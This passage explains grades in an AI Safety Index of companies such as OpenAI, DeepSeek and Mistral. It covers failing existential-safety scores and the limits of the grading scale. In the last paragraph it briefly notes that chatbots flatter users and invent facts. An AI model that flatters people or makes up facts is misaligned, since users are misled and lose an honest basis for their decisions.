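| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The best company gets a C+, though it would get an A on a curve, and the average score is about 1.27, a D. The difference from grading on a curve is clearest for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. Six of the nine companies get an F in that category.

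The fixed scale also shows changes that a ranking can miss. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, although only one company now scores higher. The drop may be small, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

These grades are also a poor guide to how often a particular chatbot flatters users or invents facts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, because they combine technical assessments with matters such as governance and transparency. A company could improve its grade by publishing more information, even if its chatbot flattered users as much as before.
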